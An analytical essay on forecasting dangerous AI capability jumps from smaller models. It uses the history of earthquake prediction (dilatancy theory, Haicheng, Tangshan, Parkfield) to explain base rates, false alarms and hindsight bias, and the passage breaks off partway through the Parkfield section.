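# Can small-scale precursors forecast dangerous capability jumps in larger AI models?

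## What a precursor is and how a forecast is scored

A precursor is a measurable signal that appears before an event and that, its proponents claim, shows the event is coming. Seismologists have spent decades looking for precursors of large earthquakes in well water, swarms of small tremors, and animal behavior. AI researchers now look for signals in smaller models, or early in training, that could show when a larger model will gain an ability that earlier ones lacked. A capability jump is a rise in what a model can do from one version to the next that is large compared with the earlier trend. The jumps that cause most concern involve dangerous capabilities, which are abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, that could do severe harm if people misused them or lost control of them.

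Developers have a practical reason to want advance notice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not release a model whose abilities reach the level labeled High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a higher level, Critical, it requires safeguards while the model is still under development, so a test at the end of training would come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. Part of that plan depends on small runs being informative about the large one, and it is far from obvious how informative they are. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international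 AI safety report published*, found the way models acquire new capabilities "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

### Earthquakes

A fault is a fracture in the Earth's crust along which rock has slipped before. Stress builds up slowly until the fault slips again. The slip starts in a small patch and spreads across the fault, causing an earthquake. Magnitude measures an earthquake's size on a logarithmic scale. Each added unit means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy, according to the archived US government table *Earthquake Facts and Statistics*.

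Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a remarkably steady proportion, which seismologists call the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes above magnitude M in some region and period, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b at 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. An active fault system will therefore produce about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6, as Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, point out. (They wrote as an international commission that Italy appointed after a disaster in 2009.)

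The law makes earthquake totals regular. *Lists, Maps, and Statistics* from the US Geological Survey (USGS) shows 104 to 185 earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 6.9 worldwide each year between 2000 and 2021, and 6 to 23 of magnitude 7 to 7.9. These counts are very useful to an engineer writing a building code, but they don't help someone decide whether to sleep outdoors tonight.

Earthquakes also cluster, which makes a smaller earthquake the most natural candidate for a precursor to a larger one. When one earthquake in a cluster is clearly the largest, seismologists call it the mainshock, the smaller ones before it foreshocks, and the smaller ones after it aftershocks. About half of California's biggest earthquakes had foreshocks, according to an older USGS text preserved in the American Geosciences Institute's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*. But only about 5% of earthquakes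 are followed within a week by a larger one nearby, according to the USGS page of the same title.

In January 2009 small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, in central Italy, and the shaking prompted school evacuations. On March 31 a government commission concluded that there was no reason to treat a run of small earthquakes as a sure precursor of a strong one. On April 6 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. The commission's conclusion was statistically correct. The tremors could be called foreshocks only after the larger earthquake, and Jordan and colleagues judged that the seismological information available beforehand was insufficient to identify them as such.

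### Language models

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters are numbers, often billions of them, that start out random. Training adjusts them to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total calculation this takes, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Loss is the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save during training. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and two models whose training differs only in the seed can learn the same skill at different times.

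Loss behaves a little like the yearly earthquake totals. It falls smoothly as models grow, and researchers describe the fall with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to training runs of different sizes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form, which in simpler letters is:

loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants estimated by the fit (a and b are unrelated to those in the earthquake law). E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Each tenfold increase in N shrinks the second term by a fixed factor, and each tenfold increase in D shrinks the third term by its own fixed factor. A developer can therefore fit the curve on small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. This takes care, because small errors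 in the fit compound over a long extrapolation.

People worry about what a model can do rather than about its loss. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores change less smoothly than loss as models grow. An explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the much-cited example of adding three-digit numbers: models did it badly up to a certain size, and then performance rose sharply. An ability is called emergent if tests find it absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so the label can depend on how the test is scored. A sharp metric gives credit only for a fully correct sum, while a smooth metric gives partial credit, such as for each correct digit. Researchers dispute how many abilities still look emergent under a smooth metric. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as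 little as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

There are three directions in which people try to forecast abilities, and success in one is only weak evidence for another.

The cleanest forecasts go from small models to a large one. The developer trains a series of models by the same recipe and extrapolates, so the lead time is measured as a multiple of compute. Forecasts from an early checkpoint to a later one stay within a single run, and their lead time is measured in further training. The messiest forecasts go from past releases to future ones, because a trend across released models mixes changes in size with changes in data and training methods, and outsiders often don't know which changed. Their lead time is measured in calendar time, which is also what a government or a software company needs in order to prepare.

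### Predictions, forecasts and alarms

Seismologists distinguish between "prediction" and "forecast", which mean the same thing in everyday speech. An earthquake prediction states when and where an earthquake will happen and how large it will be, so it turns out either right or wrong. USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?* (2025) states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. A forecast gives a probability, above zero and below one, that an earthquake will happen within a stated place, period and size range. For AI, "the next model will score above 80% on this benchmark" is a prediction, and "there is a 70% chance that it will" is a forecast.

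A vague forecast can be correct but worthless. Jordan and colleagues give the example of a forecast that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy within a year. It is almost certain to come true, but anyone with the historical averages could have made it. They therefore separate reliability, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, from skill, which is improvement over some reference method. A weak reference can make a crude forecast look skillful. Because earthquakes cluster, even a simple rule that expects more of them after the last one scores much better than the assumption that they strike at random. In AI, the weak reference would be "no progress". Models improve all the time, so predicting better models does not demonstrate skill unless the forecast also beats an extrapolation of the existing trend.

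An alarm is a yes-or-no signal with four possible outcomes. An alarm followed by the event is a hit, and an alarm followed by nothing is a false alarm. An event without an alarm is a miss, and a period with neither is a correct non-event. Two rates summarize most of this. The hit rate is the share of events that had an alarm before them. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases *without* an event in which the alarm sounded. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of *alarms* that turned out wrong. One can be very low while the other is very high, and the Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a guide for weather forecasters, distinguishes between them.

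Take an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any given week, and an alarm with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These would be superb figures for an earthquake precursor. Over 100,000 weeks the expected counts are:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 hits | 4,995 false alarms | 5,075 |
| No alarm | 20 misses | 94,905 correct non-events | 94,925 |
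| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,075 alarms, 80 are right. The chance of the event after an alarm is 80 / 5,075, or about 1.6%, and the false-alarm ratio is over 98%. A town with this alarm would hear two or three false ones a year and a true one about every 24 years. In general, with base rate p (how often the event happens anyway), hit rate h and false-alarm rate f:

chance of the event after an alarm = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

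For this alarm to be right even half the time, f would have to drop from 5% to about 0.08%. Robert Matthews of Aston University writes in the statistics magazine *Significance* that, as a rule of thumb, a positive result is more likely wrong than right unless the base rate exceeds the false-positive rate. He doubts that anyone will find an earthquake precursor with a false-positive rate that low.

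The alarm in the example still raises the chance of the event about sixteenfold, a ratio that seismologists call the probability gain. That might justify checking the fire extinguishers, but hardly evacuating a city. How often an alarm is right also depends on the base rate. If one new AI model in ten brought a dangerous jump, an alarm with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would be right 64% of the time. Nobody has a well-measured base rate for such jumps, so it is hard to say how much to trust any capability alarm, even one with good error rates.

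Plain accuracy is a bad score for rare events, as early tornado forecasts show. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for 18 regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, has the full table: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct non-events. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. The comparison was a bit unfair to Finley, who caught more than half the tornadoes and raised false alarms in only 2.6% of the cases without one. The critic's rule would have caught none.

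A forecaster can turn probabilities into alarms by sounding one whenever the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also causes more false alarms. When the probability never gets high, as with large earthquakes over days or weeks, any threshold will lead to missed events or false alarms, which is why Jordan and colleagues prefer to publish the probability itself.

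A forecast is also judged on its lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the event or, in AI, the extra training or compute between them. How much is enough depends on what people can do with it. Earthquakes send out fast, weak waves ahead of the slower destructive ones, and Japan uses those few seconds to cut the power to its bullet trains, which can slow them, as Matthews describes. An AI developer who has to build new safeguards needs much longer.

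### Signals found after the event

Many claims about earthquake precursors begin after a large earthquake, when researchers search the records from the preceding weeks and find something odd. Such a search fills in only the "event" column of the table above. To get a false-alarm rate, researchers also have to count how often the same oddity appeared in quiet weeks. Most supposed precursors frequently occur with no earthquake afterwards, according to USGS.

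The search itself also creates patterns. For each record, researchers choose which signal to use, what level counts as unusual, how many days to wait, and how far away an earthquake may be. If they try enough combinations, one will fit the past by luck. Mulargia (2001), in *Retrospective selection bias (or the benefit of hindsight)*, calls such studies "fishing expeditions" and notes that researchers aren't always aware that they are doing this.

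One example is a study of radon as an earthquake precursor in north-eastern Italy. Its proponent counted readings above 496 becquerels per cubic meter as anomalies up to 2009, and readings above about 149 from 2010 on, with no reason for the change. Mulargia, Gasperini and colleagues (2015), in *Purported precursors*, inferred that the proponent had chosen the thresholds afterwards to improve the fit. They instead used a single threshold to turn the readings into alarms, then compared these with an equal number of alarms of the same lengths placed at random times. They tried 16 combinations of waiting time and distance. In the combination where the radon alarms did best against the random ones, random alarms did at least as well 8% of the time.

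That result is less encouraging because it was one of 16 tries. If the tries were independent, luck alone would produce at least one result that good about three times in four. They overlap, so the true figure is lower. The researchers also ran the test backwards in time, and the radon matched *earlier* earthquakes slightly better than later ones. They attribute this to earthquakes crushing rock, which releases radon. Since earthquakes cluster, radon released by one can easily appear before the next.

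AI research is open to the same mistake. CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth metrics, which turned some sudden jumps into gradual slopes, only after they had seen the jumps. The slopes may well be real, but a researcher who knows where a jump is can pick, from many possible metrics, one that happens to start rising before it. Finding out whether that metric would have given a usable warning takes a prospective test, in which the forecaster fixes both the forecast and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome. Seismologists now organize such tests internationally.

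Prospective tests in seismology take a long time, as Mulargia acknowledges. AI researchers can move much faster with small models. The smallest that Lourie and colleagues used, with 4 million parameters, train in under an hour on a single chip. But large models are slow and expensive to train, and few exist. If a precursor gave no alarm for ten large models, none of which had a dangerous jump, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. A precursor with that rate would give no false alarms in ten such cases about one time in twenty.

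## The dilatancy theory and the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes

In the early 1970s many seismologists thought that routine earthquake prediction was about ten years away. They had a precursor, a physical theory of what caused it, and a formula for how it grew with the size of the earthquake. An apparent success in China in February 1975 made them more confident. Less than 18 months later, another earthquake there killed more than 240,000 people with no official warning beforehand.

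### Slower waves before earthquakes

Seismologists found the precursor in Garm, a region of Soviet Central Asia where they had run a field program since the early 1950s. They were timing the two main kinds of wave that an earthquake sends through rock. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does to air. S waves shake it from side to side. Over the same path, an S wave normally takes about 1.75 times as long as a P wave. At Garm this ratio fell by about 10% before moderate earthquakes and returned to normal just before they struck, according to Sykes in *Earthquake-Prediction Research Outside the United States*, an appendix to a 1976 US National Research Council report. The larger the earthquake, the longer the ratio stayed low.

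American seismologists heard about these results at a meeting in Moscow in 1971 and looked for the same thing in the United States. Yash Aggarwal, Lynn Sykes and others at Columbia University found it in a 1971 swarm of small earthquakes at Blue Mountain Lake, in New York State. James Whitcomb and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) found it in records from before the magnitude 6.6 San Fernando earthquake of February 1971. Both groups already knew when the earthquakes had happened.

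In the summer of 1973 Aggarwal predicted an earthquake before it happened. He concluded from the readings of seven portable seismographs at Blue Mountain Lake that an earthquake of magnitude 2.5 to 3 was imminent, and he phoned Sykes to say so. Two days later he felt an earthquake of magnitude 2.6, according to Time's *Forecast*. The prediction was a success, but a modest one, because an area that produces swarms of small earthquakes has a high base rate for them. Toksoz, in *Earthquake-Prediction Research in the United States*, also notes that the graph with the full fall and recovery includes readings that the researchers obtained or analyzed afterwards.

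### The theory

The ratio of the two wave speeds depends on how stiff the rock is:

Vp / Vs = √(K/G + 4/3)

Vp and Vs are the speeds of the P and S waves, K is the rock's resistance to squeezing, and G is its resistance to shearing. A Vp/Vs ratio of 1.75 means that K is about 1.7 times G. For the ratio to fall by 10% with G unchanged, K has to fall by about a third. Before an earthquake, the rock would have to become much easier to squeeze but hardly any easier to shear. Dry cracks could have roughly that effect.

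Researchers who crushed rock samples in the laboratory already knew that rock swells slightly before it breaks, because tiny cracks open inside it. They call this swelling dilatancy. In 1973 Christopher Scholz, Sykes and Aggarwal used it to build the dilatancy–diffusion theory, which runs as follows:

1. Stress builds up around a fault until tiny cracks open in the surrounding rock.
2. There isn't enough water in the rock to fill the new space, so the cracks stay partly dry. P waves slow down and the ratio falls. Friction across the dry fault also holds it in place for a while.
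3. Water seeps in from farther away. This is slow, because most deep rock lets little water through. As the cracks fill, P waves speed up and the ratio recovers.
4. The rising water pressure reduces the friction on the fault.
5. The fault slips.

The theory was attractive because it explained many odd observations at once. Wet cracks conduct electricity well, and the rock at Garm seemed to become 10 to 20% more conductive before moderate earthquakes. Moving water could carry radon into wells, where Soviet scientists had measured a marked rise in the gas before the 1966 Tashkent earthquake. Swelling rock should lift the ground, and surveys around Niigata in Japan showed the land starting to rise about ten years before the 1964 earthquake. But seismologists had picked out most of these signals in hindsight, so explaining many of them at once was weaker support for the theory than it seemed.

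There was good evidence for one step of the theory, that water pressure can make a fault slip. At the Rangely oil field in Colorado, USGS researchers pumped water into wells and found that earthquakes became more frequent once the pressure passed a threshold, and rarer when they drew the water out. The experiment didn't test whether the rock around a natural fault dries out and refills before an earthquake. Soviet scientists had a rival version of dilatancy in which the cracks close as the stress drops, and water isn't needed. It implied a similar fall and recovery in the wave speeds, so even perfect measurements of them would not have shown the cause.

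### A scaling law for precursors

Caltech's researchers found that the length of the anomaly rose with the square of the size of the fault. This fits the idea of seeping water, which takes about four times as long to spread twice as far. In terms of magnitude, Sykes gives the relation that both American groups discussed in 1973 as:

log₁₀ t = a + cM

Here t is the length of the anomaly, M is the magnitude of the earthquake that follows, and a and c are constants that researchers fit to past cases. The formula had the same appeal as a scaling law for language models. Small earthquakes are common, so seismologists could measure their precursors and extrapolate to the large ones they rarely observed.

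Two cases are enough for a rough version. The San Fernando anomaly lasted about three and a half years, as Time reported. The graph of Aggarwal's successful prediction covers only the last few days before the earthquake, so suppose that anomaly lasted three days. With t in days, the line through these two points has a = −1.23 and c = 0.66, and it gives:

| Magnitude | Length of the anomaly |
|---|---|
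| 2.6 | 3 days (assumed) |
| 4 | 26 days |
| 5 | 4 months |
| 6 | 1½ years |
| 6.6 | 3½ years (observed) |
| 7.3 | about 10 years |
| 8 | about 30 years |

A line always fits two points perfectly, so this illustrates the formula without testing it. The result for magnitude 7.3 depends only weakly on the assumed length of the Blue Mountain Lake anomaly. It would be about 12 years if that anomaly lasted one day, and about 9 years if it lasted five.

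If the law had held, a city could have had ten years to strengthen its buildings before a large earthquake. But the law would have been hard to use, because seismologists could learn the earthquake's size only once the wave speeds recovered, and by then the earthquake was close. After a year of low wave speeds, they could not yet tell whether a magnitude 6 earthquake was a few months away or a magnitude 7.3 was nine years away. The law would also have been slow to test for the largest earthquakes, since a single test at magnitude 8 would take a generation.

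Sykes reports that several of the better precursors in China lasted about as long as the line implied, but that scientists also saw various short-term effects that lasted far less time. At least some of the reported signals must have had another cause.

### Better measurements

For a while the predictions seemed to be working in California too. In June 1973 Caltech's Hiroo Kanamori went through old records from more than a dozen stations and found that wave speeds had changed at only one of them, Riverside. According to Caltech's *An Earthquake*, Whitcomb worked out that speeds there had been low for at least 13 months and were returning to normal by November. He predicted a shock near Riverside within three months, and one came on January 30, 1974. But by the rough formula above, 13 months of low speeds corresponds to a magnitude of about 5.8. Small shocks are common in southern California,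 so a correctly timed prediction would be much weaker evidence if the size was wrong.

Small earthquakes are also awkward wave sources for this measurement because seismologists have to estimate where and when each one began. P waves travel through the upper crust at roughly 6 kilometers a second. Over 20 kilometers, a 10% slowdown delays them by about a third of a second, and a 2-kilometer error in the earthquake's estimated location can create an apparent delay of the same size. Quarry blasts avoid most of this problem because seismologists know exactly where the quarry is, can time the explosion, and can repeat the measurement when the quarry blasts again.

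The blast measurements counted against the theory. Toksoz reports that neither the blasts nor local earthquakes revealed wave-speed changes over large areas before several California earthquakes on strike-slip faults, where the two sides slide past each other horizontally. The fairest test was probably the one in *Variation of P-wave velocity before and after the Galway Lake earthquake* (1976), by Kanamori and Fuis. Caltech had started monitoring quarry blasts in June 1973 to look for precursors, so nobody could choose the data afterwards. Two years later, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake struck near Galway Lake, in the Mojave Desert. By the rough formula, the anomaly should have lasted about five months, well inside the monitoring period, but the blasts showed no change before the earthquake.

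Some evidence did support the theory. In *Variation of P-wave velocity before the Bear Valley, California, earthquake*, Robinson, Wesson and Ellsworth (1974) found that about two months before a magnitude 5.0 earthquake, P waves began arriving nearly 0.3 seconds late at one station within a few kilometers of the earthquake's source. Toksoz suggests that on strike-slip faults the cracked zone may be small, so that waves crossing the wider region miss it. That could be true, but then seismologists could detect the precursor only from within a few kilometers, so they would have to know the earthquake's location already or cover every dangerous fault with instruments.

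It was also unclear how often wave speeds changed without an earthquake following. *Temporal changes in P-wave velocity in Southern California* (1974) reported a change with no obvious link to past earthquakes and suggested that it "may be related to future earthquake activity". Because this suggestion had no deadline, nobody could ever count the change as a false alarm. Whitcomb did make a testable prediction in 1976, when he used a wave-speed anomaly to predict an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 near Los Angeles. The earthquake never came. Between them, Aggarwal and Whitcomb had now correctly predicted two small earthquakes and raised one false alarm about a large one.

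In *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?*, Scholz (1997) argues that the field gave up on the theory too easily, complaining that researchers carried out the California tests "rather desultorily", on earthquakes of about magnitude 5, and that other seismologists were eager to accept the negative results. Scholz has an obvious stake in the theory but is right that a handful of null results on moderate earthquakes can't rule out a precursor for large ones. The positive evidence was no stronger, though. Most of it came from searches made after the earthquakes, and as measurements improved, reports of large wave-speed changes dwindled and stopped by about 1980.

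### Haicheng, 1975

After destructive earthquakes near Xingtai in 1966, Mao Zedong declared that China must learn to predict earthquakes. Most of the population lived in simple houses that were too expensive to strengthen, so getting people outdoors in time seemed the only affordable way to save them. Sykes estimates that by 1974 China's prediction program had about 10,000 trained workers, perhaps as many volunteers, and an annual cost equivalent to $50 million to $100 million. They tracked well water, radon, electric currents in the soil, the tilt of the ground and the behavior of animals. Hardly any of this work started from a theory such as dilatancy, so what happened next did not test that theory, although some scientists abroad took it as confirmation that prediction was possible.

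The most detailed early account is *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975* by Robin Adams, a New Zealand seismologist who visited the area seven and a half months after the earthquake and interviewed Chinese scientists. It describes a warning that narrowed in stages. By about 1970 the State Seismological Bureau had picked out Liaoning Province, in the north-east, because large earthquakes seemed to be migrating towards it. In June 1974, after surveys showed the ground tilting and sinking, the bureau said to expect an earthquake of about magnitude 6 in southern Liaoning that year or the next. It also named two other high-risk regions, but Adams could not find out which they were, so it is hard to say how much luck was involved in getting one of three right.

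That winter, on December 20, officials told local governments to expect an earthquake of up to magnitude 5, and one of magnitude 4.8 struck two days later. The ground kept tilting, so the seismologists decided that the main earthquake was still to come. Around the same time, authorities in the Yingkou area moved people out of their homes for two days in midwinter, and nothing happened. According to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*, the provincial earthquake office predicted another magnitude 5 earthquake by January 5. It didn't come, but 600 oil workers stayed away from their jobs.

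The foreshocks began on February 1 with a shock of magnitude 0.4, too weak to feel. A station about 20 kilometers away recorded it, apparently the first it had detected so close by. On the evening of February 3 the shocks became much more frequent. The largest came at 7:51 the next morning, with a magnitude of 4.7 in Adams's account and 5.1 in Science Friday's. In all, the station recorded 527 foreshocks, 388 of them between midnight and noon on February 4. The shocks had already begun to die down by 2 p.m., when Yingkou and Haicheng counties received a general warning to expect an earthquake within two days. The magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck at 7:36 p.m.

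The gap between the P and S waves hardly varied from one foreshock to the next, so they must all have come from a small volume of rock. Larger shocks were also unusually common. The foreshocks' b in the Gutenberg–Richter law was 0.56 instead of the usual value of about 1, which means that shocks one unit of magnitude larger were only 3.6 times rarer. Jones, Wang and colleagues (1982), in *The foreshock sequence of the February 4, 1975, Haicheng earthquake*, later found that the tight cluster lengthened as the main earthquake approached. Any of these features might help to tell foreshocks from a harmless swarm, but we can't tell from one sequence how often harmless swarms share them.

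### Who predicted it?

The Chinese government announced that it had predicted the earthquake and saved thousands of lives. According to USGS, a US delegation that visited in 1976 concluded that the prediction was based mainly on the foreshocks and that the rest of the method was hard to assess. Outsiders could learn little more for the next 30 years.

Then Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues got access to formerly classified documents and to people who had taken part, and published their findings in 2006. According to the summary in *This Day in History*, in the magazine That's, they found that there had been no official short-term prediction, only predictions by individual scientists. This is hard to reconcile with the orderly sequence that Adams heard from officials, but the team's version is more credible because they worked from records of the time. *A genuine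 quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006) reports that they still regarded the prediction as genuine, but described it as "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment and good luck".

Much of the credit belongs to local people, above all Cao Xianqing, a former army officer who ran the earthquake office in Yingkou County. By late January Cao was so sure a big earthquake was coming that he had arranged rescue and transport teams and more than 55,000 pounds of baked food. After the large foreshock on the morning of February 4, only some local officials ordered evacuations. Science Friday reports that many people left their homes without an order, and that a projectionist in one village showed films outdoors to keep people outside.

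According to Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* (2016), Cao relied partly on the foreshocks and partly on a book of local history that said heavy autumn rain would "surely be followed" by a winter earthquake. The autumn of 1974 had been wet. Nearby irrigation turned out to have caused some of the other anomalies. Chinese seismologists were also under political pressure. They told Adams, "Chairman Mao told us to predict earthquakes, so we had to."

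The earthquake killed 2,041 people and injured 27,538. USGS cites an estimate that deaths and injuries would have exceeded 150,000 without the prediction and evacuation, while another USGS account puts the likely casualties at 100,000. The evacuation surely saved many lives, but these estimates probably overstate its effect. Many of the region's wood-framed houses withstood the shaking fairly well. The most dangerous buildings were newer schools, offices and shops made of brick and concrete, which were mostly empty at that hour. After a day and a half of constant tremors, many people would have gone outside anyway.

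The timing was lucky too. Adams's hosts agreed that if the earthquake had not struck until the early morning, many people would already have gone back indoors. It was below freezing, and the warning covered two days.

Haicheng is one successful prediction, but judging how reliable a precursor is also requires counting the misses and false alarms. Chinese scientists told American visitors in 1974 that they had predicted several earthquakes, failed to predict others and raised some false alarms, but that they were not ready to tabulate the results. Foreshocks are generally a poor basis for evacuation. A larger earthquake follows a tremor only about 5% of the time, so a town that evacuated after every tremor would do so needlessly about 19 times for each time it was right. The odds were presumably better at Haicheng, where the foreshock sequence was unusually intense, but nobody knows by how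 much.

### Tangshan, 1976

Tangshan was an industrial city of about a million people, some 450 kilometers from Haicheng. At 3:42 a.m. on July 28, 1976, a fault beneath the city slipped, causing an earthquake with an estimated magnitude of 7.5 to 7.8. *Earthquake forecasting and its verification* gives an official death toll of about 242,000 and unofficial reports as high as 655,000. The national program that claimed to have predicted the Haicheng earthquake issued no official short-term warning for Tangshan.

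Accounts disagree about whether the Tangshan earthquake had observable precursors. USGS states that scientists observed none of the Haicheng precursors there. The Christian Science Monitor's *The highly uncertain art of earthquake forecasting* (1980) reports that precursors "very much like those of the Haicheng quake" led to a long-range warning and then an intermediate one, but that the signals then stopped, a few days before the earthquake. The full title of a 2008 Chinese review, *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake*, also refers to "negligence" at Tangshan, which suggests that someone could have done better.

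Part of the disagreement is about which precursors people mean. Tangshan had no significant foreshocks, and foreshocks were the reason people had left their houses at Haicheng. But monitoring stations around Tangshan reported many other anomalies. *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley, 2020) analyzes a list that a Chinese scientist published in 1981. The list has 159 anomalies for Tangshan, in measurements such as well levels, radon and soil resistivity, and 58 for Haicheng. About two-thirds of the anomalies for each earthquake fall in the final year before it.

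They argue that a simple running count could have given a few days' warning. They fitted a curve in which anomalies arrive faster and faster as a critical date approaches:

rate ∝ (T − t)^(−α) × (1 + β cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ))

Here t is the current date and T is the critical date, when the earthquake should come. The power α controls how steeply the rate rises, and the cosine adds bursts that come closer together over time. Sornette and colleagues then treated the earthquake's date as unknown and refitted the curve for each of the last 50 days before it. The estimate of T was very uncertain until about 30 days before the earthquake, improved from about 20 days before, and in the final week indicated that the earthquake was imminent. In simulations, an alarm based on the curve went off within the last ten days about 93% of the time.

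This shows how much a retrospective analysis can leave out. The simulations assumed that anomalies follow the curve, so the 93% measures how well the method works if its central assumption is true. The list was also incomplete. It includes electric-current anomalies from 13 stations, while an official Chinese map shows 41 stations, 15 of which recorded no anomaly. Dry weather before the earthquake would have lowered well levels and raised radon concentrations anyway. The number of reported anomalies can also rise because more people are looking for them, and people had good reason to look after Haicheng.

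The biggest gap, which Sornette and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had no record of anomalies in periods without an earthquake, so they could not estimate a false-alarm rate. They do show that a steady rate of anomalies is extremely improbable. But judging a warning system requires knowing how often similar accelerations occur without an earthquake following, and their list covers only the periods before two earthquakes. Another weakness is that the curve fits the data from Tangshan, which nobody predicted, but not the data from Haicheng.

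Even if seismologists had known the exact date of the earthquake, they would not have known where it would strike. The anomalies were scattered across the Beijing–Tianjin–Tangshan region, and the ground-stress anomalies pointed more towards Beijing than Tangshan. Some radon anomalies shortly before the earthquake were more than 400 kilometers away. Gravity and magnetic anomalies appeared farther from Tangshan as the date approached, which confused the seismologists. Evacuating the whole region, including Beijing, for several days on this evidence would have been an enormous gamble.

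Both accounts are partly right. Many unusual readings preceded Tangshan, but the one signal that had worked at Haicheng was missing, and no one has shown that the others could have been used to distinguish an approaching earthquake from a dry year. *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* (2025), a more recent analysis, also finds a weaker statistical signal before Tangshan than before Haicheng. It concludes that such methods help only when an earthquake's build-up happens to produce a clear enough sequence of precursors, which nobody can know in advance.

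### The money arrives anyway

Governments had already committed to earthquake prediction. Japan spent $28 million on its prediction program between 1965 and 1975, not counting salaries, and doubled the budget in 1974. The US National Research Council concluded in 1976 that prediction "may be possible within 10 years in well-instrumented areas", given enough commitment. Congress created the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program in 1977, after the Tangshan earthquake.

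Sources disagree on how much of the American money went to prediction. Johnson (2012), in *Earthquake prediction*, writes that up to half of the program's $30 million budget was meant for it. Nautilus reports that USGS put $15.76 million, over half its research budget, into prediction in 1978. Scholz says that prediction never made up more than 20% of the part of the program that USGS ran. The figures may differ because the sources define prediction research differently or use different totals.

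The money bought many instruments, which produced many signals. John Filson, who ran the USGS earthquake office at the time, told Johnson that scientists would phone him during dinner to say their equipment had picked up something big and he had better act. After two or three days with no earthquake, Filson would call back and learn that a capacitor had burnt out. Funding for independent prediction research gradually shrank, and the American effort ended up concentrated on a short stretch of the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield, California.

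## The Parkfield and Tokai monitoring programmes

Parkfield is a tiny town on the San Andreas Fault, about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Seismologists chose it because they thought they knew roughly when its next earthquake was due. They could install instruments and wait for it, whereas much of the early work behind the dilatancy theory had relied on searching old records after an earthquake. Japan had started similar monitoring a few years earlier in Tokai, a region on its Pacific coast. The earthquake expected there was about magnitude 8 and would release about a thousand times as much energy as the one expected at Parkfield.

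### The forecast for Parkfield

Seismologists expected an earthquake at Parkfield because they believed some stretches of fault break repeatedly in much the same way. They call the repeated event a characteristic earthquake. Its magnitude, location and rupture length stay the same, and its starting point and rupture direction sometimes do too.

Parkfield looked like the best example. To the northwest, the two sides of the fault creep past each other without large earthquakes. To the southeast, the fault is locked and last slipped in a great earthquake in 1857. The stretch in between, about 25 kilometers long, seemed to stick for a couple of decades and then slip in an earthquake of about magnitude 6. The consecutive earthquakes of 1934 and 1966 both began under Middle Mountain, ruptured southeast, and came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock.

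*The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) uses the dates of six earthquakes, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them are 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a mean of 21.9, which puts the next earthquake in 1988. But the gaps vary too much to support a narrow window around that date.

They got a narrow window by treating 1934 as an exception. In their model, stress builds at a steady rate and the fault has to slip when the stress reaches a fixed limit, so an earthquake can't be late. It can be early if something sets it off, and a magnitude 5.0 shock 55 hours before the 1934 earthquake might have done so. An early earthquake doesn't change the schedule for later ones. The 44 years from 1922 to 1966 therefore count as two normal gaps of 22 years. Bakun and Lindh numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, left out number 5, and fitted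 a straight line to the other five dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7n

For n = 7 this gives the start of 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years either way. They concluded that the earthquake should come before 1993.

Putting 1934 back into the calculation moves the expected date to 1983 and widens the margin to about 17 years either way. Even without 1934, the fit rests on three single gaps and one double gap. Bakun and Lindh acknowledged in a note that the significance of the confidence interval was "extremely limited". The same note gives two lower probabilities for an earthquake by the spring of 1993. One is 67%, from a separate analysis of long-term probabilities. The other is 31%, which assumes that Parkfield earthquakes strike at random with the same average gap and is therefore the natural reference forecast. The 95% became the official figure.

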